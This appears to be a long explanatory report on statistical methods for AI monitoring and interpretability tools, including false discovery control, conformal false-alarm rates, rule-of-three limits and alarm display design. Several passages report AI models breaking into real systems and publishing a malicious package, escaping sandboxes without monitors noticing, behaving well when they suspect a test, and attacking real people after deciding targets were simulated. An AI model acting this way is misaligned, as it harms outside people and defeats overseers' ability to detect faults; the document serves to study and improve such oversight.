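Without a correction, the tool would report four features. Bonferroni leaves one and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps feature 2, even though it misses its own cut-off, because a feature later in the ranking meets its cut-off. Either method can return an empty list. Bonferroni is the better choice if a single false finding would do serious harm, for example by leading to a wrong accusation of sabotage. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a reviewer who will check every finding and can tolerate a few false ones.

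*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate another way, by giving each of the 512 most active features in a small language model's sparse autoencoder an artificial copy, called a knockoff. The knockoffs correlate with one another much as the features do, but have no link of their own to the labels, which mark film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier uses the features and knockoffs together, and each feature's score is its weight in the classifier minus its knockoff's weight. A feature with no real link to the labels is as likely to score below −0.158 as above 0.158, so the number of scores below −0.158 estimates how many of those above 0.158 are false.

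With a target false discovery rate of 10%, this method selected 129 features. The test does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations, because it may have lacked the data to detect weaker links. The guarantee on the false discovery rate assumes that a normal distribution describes the features well, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero. Starting with the most active features could also exclude a rare one that an overseer needs.

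A correction for multiple testing works only if it counts every test, including those nobody reports. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had AI agents analyse data with no real effect and found that some still gave a strong "yes". Most of these agents had misunderstood statistical significance or tried several models and relied on the most significant one. One agent got a *p*-value of 0.78, which is no evidence of an effect, but apparently took the high number as strong support.

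Corrections also increase the number of null models needed. To reach a *p*-value of 0.00005 with the formula above, a researcher would need at least 19,999 null models. But 20 may be enough if the question is only whether the top feature is stronger than it would be by chance. The researcher can use the highest score among all 1,000 features as the statistic and repeat the whole search on each null model. A tool could test a heat map over a transcript in the same way, by comparing the transcript's highest sentence score with the highest sentence scores in harmless transcripts of similar length.

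### Choosing a false-alarm rate

A tool that flags unusual transcripts can use almost the same formula, with harmless transcripts in place of null models. The result is a conformal *p*-value, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The tool scores *n* harmless transcripts that it did not see in training, called the calibration set, and then calculates for each new transcript

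*p* = (1 + number of calibration transcripts that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose there are 99 calibration transcripts and three score at least as high as the new one. The new transcript's *p*-value is then 4/100, or 0.04. A tool that flags every transcript with a *p*-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts on average. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this guarantee hardly depends on how the tool computes its scores. However, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A tool that scored transcripts at random would also meet it, but would catch only about 5% of the harmful ones.

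The guarantee requires the new harmless transcript and the calibration transcripts to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Exchangeability would fail if the calibration transcripts came from coding tasks and the new ones from customer service, and it could fail after an update to the model.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read an AI agent's activations. In a test where agents encountered malicious instructions, thresholds intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao also warns against calibrating on one unit and raising alarms on another. For example, if each of ten attempts at a task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across the task is about 40%.

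Even with exchangeable transcripts, the 5% limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration transcripts, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between about 2% and 9%, and an unlucky set will affect every later decision that uses it. Bates and colleagues therefore also provide adjusted *p*-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%.

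Gao uses a similar guarantee to work out how many harmless cases a monitor needs. If the threshold is the highest score among *n* independent harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if none of those cases came from the highest-scoring 5%, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. That probability falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. For a 10% false-alarm rate the minimum is 29, but one of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases. The system therefore set no threshold, instead of reporting its lack of alarms as a false-alarm rate of zero.

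A tool that checks many transcripts must still correct for multiple testing. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for conformal *p*-values, again on average over calibration sets. But Fisher's test, a standard way to combine *p*-values to judge whether a batch contains anything unusual, can give too many false alarms. The *p*-values all depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be too low together. With a large calibration set and three times as many new cases, a Fisher's test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time.

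### Testing a region the tool has chosen

Testing a heat map's highlighted region on the same image the tool used to choose it can also make chance variation look significant. In the earlier example of 100 harmless scores drawn from a normal distribution, the highest was 2.51 on average. A single score that high has a *p*-value of 0.006, but that calculation doesn't account for the tool choosing the highest of 100 scores. The chance that the highest score reaches 2.51 is about 45%.

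Selective inference corrects for the fact that the tool chose which region to test. In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) test whether the highlighted part of a brain scan differs in average brightness from the same part of a healthy scan. They assume that each image consists of a fixed signal plus normally distributed noise. They then calculate how often noise alone would produce a difference at least as large, counting only images for which the tool would highlight the same region. To make this feasible, they vary the images only in the direction that changes the difference, and find which variations produce the same highlight.

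An ordinary test gave a *p*-value of 0.00 for one scan without a tumour, while the selective test gave 0.43. Both tests gave 0.00 for a scan with a tumour. In simulations, the selective test kept false alarms at the intended 5%, while the ordinary test did not. The Bonferroni correction also controlled false alarms but found the fewest real differences, because it had to allow for every region the tool could have highlighted, and even a 256-pixel image has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions.

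*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to compare the brightness inside and outside the highlighted region. In its example of a scan without a tumour, the *p*-value rose from 0.000 to 0.801.

These tests show whether the highlighted part of the image is different, but not whether the network relied on it. A watermark could pass because it changes the brightness, even if the network doesn't use it. The method also needs a model of the noise, which is plausible for the pixels of a scan but has no obvious equivalent for the words of a transcript.

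### Testing claims about circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test the claim that a small circuit performs a particular task. One of their examples completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They set three strict requirements:

- The circuit should perform as well as the whole model.
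- The rest of the model should retain no information about the task.
- The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

The test for the last requirement, that the circuit has no unnecessary connections, adds random connections to the circuit and measures how much removing one of them changes the circuit's performance. An original connection is probably unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing a random one. The test uses a Bonferroni correction because it checks many connections.

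Two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into models met all three requirements. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one met the last two requirements, one met only the last, and two met none. The two that met none, including the circuit for years, still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they were far from arbitrary, but they were not exact. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years without making it less faithful to the model. A display of that circuit would therefore have highlighted many parts that did not matter.

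A circuit passes the first two requirements if the test fails to find a difference or a remaining link. A test with too little data would therefore pass a bad circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Cost and exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection that such tests take too much work by pointing out that most of its null models need no retraining. Shuffling the labels, rotating the activations or randomizing part of a network takes at most one extra run of the model each time, and 20 null models are enough to reach a *p*-value below 0.05. Software can also make selective inference easier, such as *si4onnx* (2025), a Python package that applies it to deep learning models.

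This reply is convincing for a probe, but less so for an AI agent that audits a model and writes a report. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish, so the null models would have to be trained models that behave well. In the blind audit described earlier, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Twenty benign models would require about 42,000, and researchers would first have to establish that the models were benign. But they could reuse the results in later audits, as long as the tool and the test scenarios stayed the same.

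Another objection is that strict tests could stifle exploratory work, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that its framework is not meant for such work. Leavitt and Morcos encourage researchers to start from intuition, provided they turn it into a claim that a later test could prove wrong. They note that researchers can test an idea with a different tool from the one that suggested it. The explanations of Claude's unexpected replies in Russian were useful in this way because they led researchers to faulty training examples, which could be checked directly.

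An overseer can do the same by separating the search from the test. Suppose a tool searches 1,000 features using half the transcripts, and a researcher picks the five most promising. If the researcher then tests only those five on the other half, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.01 instead of 0.00005. The tool can show all five as suggestions for what to read, but should label them as findings only if they pass the second test.

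## How much does a clean result prove?

If none of the five features passes the second test, the tool's result is null. How much this should reassure an overseer depends on how likely the tool was to find a fault if there was one.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and audits it with a tool that flags 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the fault, and the tool would flag 60 of them and pass 40. It would flag 90 of the 900 sound models and pass 810. So 850 models would pass, and 40 of those, or 4.7%, would have the fault. A clean result therefore roughly halves the probability of a fault.

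This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and the earlier formula for the odds after no highlight gives the same answer. The table shows the results for other sensitivities, with the false-alarm rate kept at 10%.

| Sensitivity | Probability after a clean result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 31% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

A tool with a sensitivity of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10% passes 90% of faulty models and 90% of sound ones, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that a model is faulty. The false-alarm rate largely determines how much an alert proves, but as long as it is low, it has little effect on how much a clean result proves. Cutting it from 10% to zero in the first example would only lower the 4.7% to 4.3%.

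A second clean audit helps only if it could catch what the first one missed. If each audit had an independent 60% chance of catching the fault, two clean results would lower the probability of a fault from 10% to 2.1%. But the 40% of faults that the tool misses may be kinds it can't detect. If it gives the same answer every time, running it again leaves the probability at 4.7%, the same as after one clean result.

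### Zero failures in 300 trials

Overseers often run many trials and see no failures. If a model fails in a share *r* of independent trials, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, because a model that failed more often than that would produce 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time. Gao's minimum of 59 harmless cases for a 5% false-alarm rate comes from the same calculation.

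A limit of 1% may not be reassuring for a widely used agent, since it allows up to 10,000 failures in a million tasks. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The rule also assumes that the tool catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction *s* of them, the limit after *n* clean trials rises to about 3/(*sn*). For 300 trials, that is 1.7% if the tool catches 60% of failures and 10% if it catches 10%.

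The limit can be far too low if the trials resemble one another. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 30 times, and the model always responds the same way to a given scenario. The test then has only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%.

It can also be wrong if the trials differ from real use. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

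Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it later built a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. No number of clean trials of the earlier kinds would have revealed this.

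### "No difference found" and "no important difference"

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be tested. They give it 50 tasks that look like a test and 50 that look like ordinary use. It misbehaves in five of the first group (10%) and eight of the second (16%). The difference is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.37), but its 90% confidence interval runs from −5 to +17 percentage points, so the model could still misbehave far more often in ordinary use. If the researchers reported only that they found no effect, readers would not learn of this possibility.

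Equivalence testing requires researchers to show that any difference is small. They first state the largest difference they would ignore, such as two percentage points. They then test whether the data rule out both an increase and a decrease of at least that size. In this example, that means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 percentage points.

With 5,000 tasks in each setting and misbehaviour rates of 10% and 10.6%, the interval would run from −0.4 to +1.6 percentage points, so the model would pass. With 50 tasks in each, it could not pass even if both rates were exactly 10%, because the interval would extend about ten points either side of zero. A study with too little data would therefore fail to show equivalence rather than produce a clean result. The circuit tests by Shi and colleagues would be stricter in this form, because a circuit could no longer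 pass for lack of data.

Drug regulators use this method for generic medicines. They typically require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%. Researchers studying AI behaviour have no such convention, so they have to justify how large a difference they choose to tolerate. A difference of two percentage points might be acceptable for rude replies but far too large for sabotage.

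### Planting faults to measure sensitivity

Clean results can't show how sensitive a tool is. Researchers can measure sensitivity with positive controls, which are faults they plant to see whether a tool or reviewer catches them. The models with implanted behaviours in AuditBench serve as positive controls for auditing agents, as did the three saboteurs in the blind audit.

Airports use positive controls during ordinary work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial, whether or not they spotted it. Real threats are too rare to show how often a screener would catch one, so supervisors use the planted images to estimate it.

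Planted images may also keep screeners alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding artificial threats makes targets less rare, though the experiment did not test whether this helps professional screeners.

The Claude Code experiment similarly planted commands in an approval queue, and its testers rejected only 13.6% of them. Suppose a command has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a reviewer rejects 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. The reviewer's approval would lower the chance only to 9%. Planting errors in a real queue takes some of the reviewer's attention, and the system must make sure that a planted command can never run.

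A few positive controls give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a transcript that should have been in that set but had been overlooked. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

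The four known incidents acted as positive controls, although nobody had planted them. Finding all four makes the null result more convincing, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them doesn't show whether the search would recognize a very different kind of incident.

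A tool's average sensitivity can also hide which faults it misses. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One set, which read the models' written reasoning, caught two incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, which involved Mythos 5. Those monitors classified the environment as simulated because of what the model had written in its reasoning.

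Overall sensitivity also depends on how much of an agent's work the monitors cover. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, lists separate claims for independent evaluators to check inside AI companies. One is that monitors cover every internal use of a model, and another is that they would detect a model operating there without authorization. If monitors cover 80% of an agent's work and catch 75% of the misconduct in that portion, their overall sensitivity is 60%. Anthropic's first search failed at coverage because it missed transcripts, while the monitors misled by Mythos 5's reasoning failed at detection.

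Researchers also need to repeat the measurement when the model changes. UK AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The monitor's sensitivity to the newer model's attempts was therefore at most 55%.

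These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and the model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. But the trend is a problem for anyone relying on an old measurement. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AISI's technical report, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

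### When the model suspects a test

An AI model may behave well because it suspects a test, whereas a planted image cannot change because a screener is looking for it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can recognize evaluations could appear harmless in them and act differently once deployed. Even a tool that read the evaluation transcripts perfectly would find no misconduct, because they would contain none.

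UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon also wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

The 96% figure shows that the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, which is weaker than believing it. It does not show that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't considered this. A well-behaved model might often wonder about being tested and act the same either way. The figure would also matter less if the model wondered just as often in ordinary use, because its suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real work.

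But the figure does mean that clean results from that test provide little direct evidence of how the model behaves when it does not consider that it might be in a test. Suppose a model produces 300 clean runs and considers this possibility in 288 of them. If its behaviour depends on that thought, only the other 12 runs show how it behaves without it. The upper limit on its failure rate without that thought is then 22% instead of 1%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Even those 12 runs may mislead, because the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

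The effect on the Bayesian calculation can be just as large. Suppose a faulty model behaves like a sound one whenever it considers that it might be in a test, which happens in 96% of runs. The tool has a 60% chance of flagging the fault in the other 4% of runs, and a 10% chance of a false alarm in the rest. Its sensitivity in a single run is then 12%, so a clean run lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to only 9.8%. This is the worst case. If suspicion doesn't affect behaviour, a clean run still lowers the probability to 4.7%.

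To place a model between these extremes, researchers need to know how suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema discusses a related figure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because readers need that estimate to decide how far to discount the clean results.

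A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make its behaviour worse. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Suspicion is therefore a reason to discount a model's good behaviour in a test, but not its bad behaviour.

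One remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The models could not reliably tell the study's transcripts from real deployment data, which makes the clean results more informative. However, a model that cannot tell the two apart may still suspect that both are tests.

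Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, partly so that they can adjust a model's activations during a test. Researchers could use such adjustments to weaken the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. An equivalence test would suit this experiment, because the aim is to show that any change is small. The result would still leave some doubt, since the adjustment might not remove all of that awareness or might alter the behaviour in other ways.

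### How developers word negative findings

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, meaning an especially serious way around its safeguards. This statement would be true after one hour of searching or a thousand, and it doesn't include how much effort went into the search or how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed.

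Souly and colleagues report "no confirmed instances of research sabotage", which leaves open whether there were unconfirmed ones. UK AISI says more about the limits of a similar result for two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI explains that this is not enough to conclude that models never would, because these two may have behaved differently after recognizing the test and the researchers tried only a limited number of scenarios. These caveats explain why the result might be wrong, but they don't quantify the sensitivity of the tests.

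Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, describes a check done before training to find flaws in the training tasks that could reward bad behaviour. Anthropic says it has "not quantified the effectiveness" of this check. The check found numerous problems but missed some tasks that went on to affect training, so its sensitivity is above zero and below 100%. Anthropic also describes a test of recall, another word for sensitivity, for its monitoring of training itself.

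The update also explains why Anthropic takes the lack of warning signs from its earlier models as evidence that they had no dangerous hidden goals. Anthropic believes these models could not have hidden such goals reliably across so much use, so warning signs would have appeared. It accepts that this reasoning would fail for a model that decided it could not risk getting caught, but considers such a decision very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

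Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a similar case for newer models. It first argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later uses the alignment assessment to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The later argument requires the assessment to be sensitive enough to detect such misalignment, and the first claim supports that. The report lists two limitations, either of which would make the clean results weaker evidence: covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and models may be aware of being tested more often.

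A negative finding is also hard to interpret if readers don't know what would have counted as a positive one. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, the model remains below Anthropic's second threshold for help with biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with this conclusion but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that the method is sensitive enough to detect in advance when a model becomes dangerous.

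In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. This change was reasonable, because when a fault escapes a set of tests, overseers should lower their estimate of the tests' sensitivity. That also weakens the clean results the same tests gave for other models.

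## How should a tool show that it found nothing, and does that help?

A reviewer can judge how much a clean result means only if the display shows that the tool ran, what it checked and how often it catches faults. Before designing such a display, a developer has to decide when the tool should highlight nothing.

The formula for when a person should respond to an alarm also works for deciding when to raise one. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

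*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a case is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of harm. The tool should flag a case with a 3% chance of harm, even though 97 out of 100 such flags will be false. The harm from a false alarm includes the reviewer's lost time and any loss of attention to later alerts, so the threshold should be higher if alert fatigue is severe.

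The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the cases a tool rates at 2% are harmful. A classifier can rank cases well without being calibrated. For example, a developer might train one on transcripts of which half are harmful, then use it where only one in 1,000 is. If the transcripts are otherwise similar, a transcript that the classifier rates 95% likely to be harmful has only about a 2% chance of being harmful. That is barely high enough to justify a flag, and a tool that used the classifier's ratings uncorrected would flag far too many transcripts.

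*Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* checks the calibration of a model that uses wearable sensors to detect when someone is getting out of bed. The model's average predicted probability was 2.0%, close to the actual rate of 2.1%. But most of its predictions were near 0 or 1, so there were few cases for checking the probabilities in between, where a threshold might lie.

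Lowering that model's alarm threshold from 0.70 to 0.20 raised its sensitivity from 87% to 94%, but also raised false alarms from 0.7 to 4 per hour. By the cost formula, a threshold of 0.20 is right if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, while 0.70 is right only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss.

### When a tool should decline to answer

A tool can also abstain, explicitly declining to answer because its evidence is too weak. Chow's rule, a standard result in statistics, extends the cost formula to this third option by choosing whichever of silence, flagging and abstaining has the lowest expected cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 50, and abstaining costs 0.5 because it sends the transcript to a slower but more accurate AI model. Under the rule, the tool stays silent when the probability of harm is below 1%, flags the transcript when it is above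 50%, and abstains in between.

If abstaining created as much work as a false alarm, for example because a person had to read the whole transcript either way, it would never be the best option. Abstaining therefore makes sense only if it leads to less work than an ordinary alert.

Chow's rule also assumes that the tool can estimate the probability. When it can't, for example because a transcript is in a language it handles badly, it may need to abstain. The activation monitor that set no threshold because it had too few harmless cases abstained for a similar reason.

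A selective predictor is an AI system that answers some cases and defers the rest to people. Researchers usually evaluate it by assuming that people handle the deferred cases as they would without AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that this assumption was wrong in a task using real conservation data. People became significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but not what it had predicted.

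*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of an AI's predictions about a case reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased clinicians' false negatives. The paper suggests that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Withholding predictions had a negative effect on clinicians who were new to AI but not on those with experience of it, so training might help.

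The clinicians had to interpret gaps among the AI's other predictions, and a gap in a list of findings is easy to mistake for a negative result. A tool that checks transcripts for ten kinds of misconduct could cause the same mistake. If it finds one kind, rules out six and cannot judge the other three, it should print "could not judge" beside those three instead of leaving them blank.

### Scores with a fixed meaning

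The two transcripts that looked identical after rescaling would look different on a colour scale with fixed ends. The most suspicious sentence in transcript A, which scored 0.05, would be almost white, and the one in transcript B, which scored 0.90, would be dark red. Reviewers would still need to learn what the colours mean, so a legend could show scored reference examples, such as a routine transcript, a borderline one and a confirmed case of misconduct.

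Some mammography software already uses a fixed scale. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) studied one such system in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*. It scores each examination from 1 to 10, and its developers set the scale so that about a tenth of screening mammograms get each score. Each score therefore ranks an examination against a fixed reference population, so a clinic can have a day with no 10s.

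The researchers applied the system to 9,581 past examinations, including 68 in which radiologists had found cancer.

| Score | Examinations | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,829 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 3,253 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 6–10 | 4,499 | 61 | 13.6 |

The last column would be useful on the display, because a reader might otherwise take a score of 7 out of 10 to mean a 70% chance of cancer. Fewer than 2% of the examinations in the top group had led to a cancer diagnosis. A low score did not rule out cancer. Three radiologists reviewed the seven cancers that scored 5 or below and judged six of them clearly visible.

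Even the first row, with no cancers in 1,829 examinations, leaves some doubt, because the rule of three puts the upper limit on the cancer rate at about 1.6 per 1,000. "No cancers found in 1,829 examinations with this score" would therefore be a better message than "clear". Lång and colleagues did not test how radiologists would read when they could see the scores, but they expected the scores to affect both sensitivity and false alarms.

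When almost every item scores low, a reviewer using a fixed colour scale can't see which pale item to read first. Showing the rank beside the level solves this. A tool might report that a transcript is "1st of 40, but 70% of harmless batches this size have a higher top score". The reviewer can see from the rank which transcript to read first, and from the comparison that there may be no need to read any. The comparison has to use the top scores of other batches, not the scores of single transcripts.

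Reviewers would also have to use the level, not just the rank. The British breast-screening readers described earlier often dismissed false marks that came with low scores, which gives some reason for optimism.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, uses different signals for alerts that are more and less likely to be true. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three versions of an alarm system in a simulated chemical plant. In the study, 44 students did arithmetic while deciding whether to repair containers that the system flagged. They could not check the containers themselves. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and every version flagged the same number.

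| System | Signal | Share true | Students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert level | Red alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two alert levels | Red alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three alert levels | Red alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students could not tell which alerts of a given colour were true, so these response rates imply about 22 needless repairs with one alert level, 11 with two and 9 with three. They also imply that students ignored about 13, 12 and 9 flagged faults. Wiczorek and colleagues found that both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs, but found no significant difference in misses. With about 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest reduction in misses.

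The students lost two points for either kind of error, so they were right to ignore a warning that was true 29% of the time. For a reviewer with a 2% threshold, even the yellow warnings, which were true 18% of the time, would be worth checking, yet students ignored almost all of them. Labels that name an action, such as "read now" and "read today", might therefore be safer than labels that give only the tool's confidence.

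More alert levels do not always help. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 students to look for forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. An automated aid used either two messages, "danger" and "safe", or four, adding "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. Zhou measured performance with *d*′, a score for how well someone separates bags with and without forbidden items, where 0 means guessing.

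When the aid was right 90% of the time, students did worse with four messages than with two. Their average *d*′ with four messages was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to follow its advice without looking. The uncertain messages may have encouraged them to overrule an aid that was usually better than they were. The number of messages made no significant difference when the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time. Each level of reliability had only six students, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

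*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports the opposite pattern in a related experiment. A more transparent detection aid led people to raise more false alarms when it was 33% or 66% accurate, but not when it was 83% accurate. So developers cannot assume that more information about a tool's reliability will improve decisions, and should test the display at the accuracy the tool will have in use.

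### Uncertainty in written findings

A language model can state its uncertainty in words or as a percentage, but it generates that statement too. The activation oracles described earlier wrote confidence figures that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among 20 repeated answers distinguished them much better. A tool could print "3 of 20 runs reported this problem" beside a finding, ideally with how often past findings with that level of agreement proved correct.

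Such a figure would not replace a null option, because all 20 runs might report the same nonexistent problem. The developer would need to measure how often runs agree on models known to be harmless.

A confidence figure may also encourage people to rely on a tool too much. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment does not settle this, because the researchers removed the AI assistant's verdict, confidence and explanation together. Until someone tests the figure separately, it seems safer to show reviewers the evidence for an uncertain finding first.

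### The dark cockpit

Aircraft designers have developed the "dark cockpit", in which warning lights stay off while everything works. *The dark cockpit* (Gandini, 2026), an interview in a management magazine, explains the idea from an airline captain's point of view. Pilots of older aircraft had to read many gauges and remember which readings were normal, and some crews included a flight engineer to monitor them.

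If a fuel pump fails on the Boeing 737 that Gandini flies, a "Master Caution" light comes on in front of the pilot. A panel to the right then shows the word "fuel", and a light in the fuel section shows that the specific problem is low pressure.

A panel can stay dark only if it uses absolute signals, such as a fixed limit for low pressure. If it always lit up the worst-performing system, it would never be dark.

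*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, likewise advises against alerts for conditions the crew does not need to know about. It ranks alerts by how urgently the crew must notice and respond to them. Maintenance messages may still appear if they do not interfere with the alerts.

Gandini describes the benefits from experience, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of pilots' errors with dark and lit panels would be. The design also has a weakness, because a broken warning light looks the same as a working one when nothing is wrong. On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed on take-off from Madrid. *Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) lists the crew's mistakes and an inoperative take-off warning system among the factors. The system should have warned the crew that they had not configured the aircraft correctly. Aviation Safety Network records that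 investigators could not reliably establish why it failed.

The FAA tells designers to consider failures of an alert as well as failures of the system it monitors, including any single fault that could disable both. An AI monitor that runs on the same computer as the agent it checks could have this problem, because the agent might crash the computer or shut the monitor down. An indicator showing the time of the last completed check would help reviewers notice that the monitor had stopped. Running a planted fault through the monitor at regular intervals would be a stronger test, since a monitor can keep running after it has stopped detecting anything.

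### Four messages instead of a blank screen

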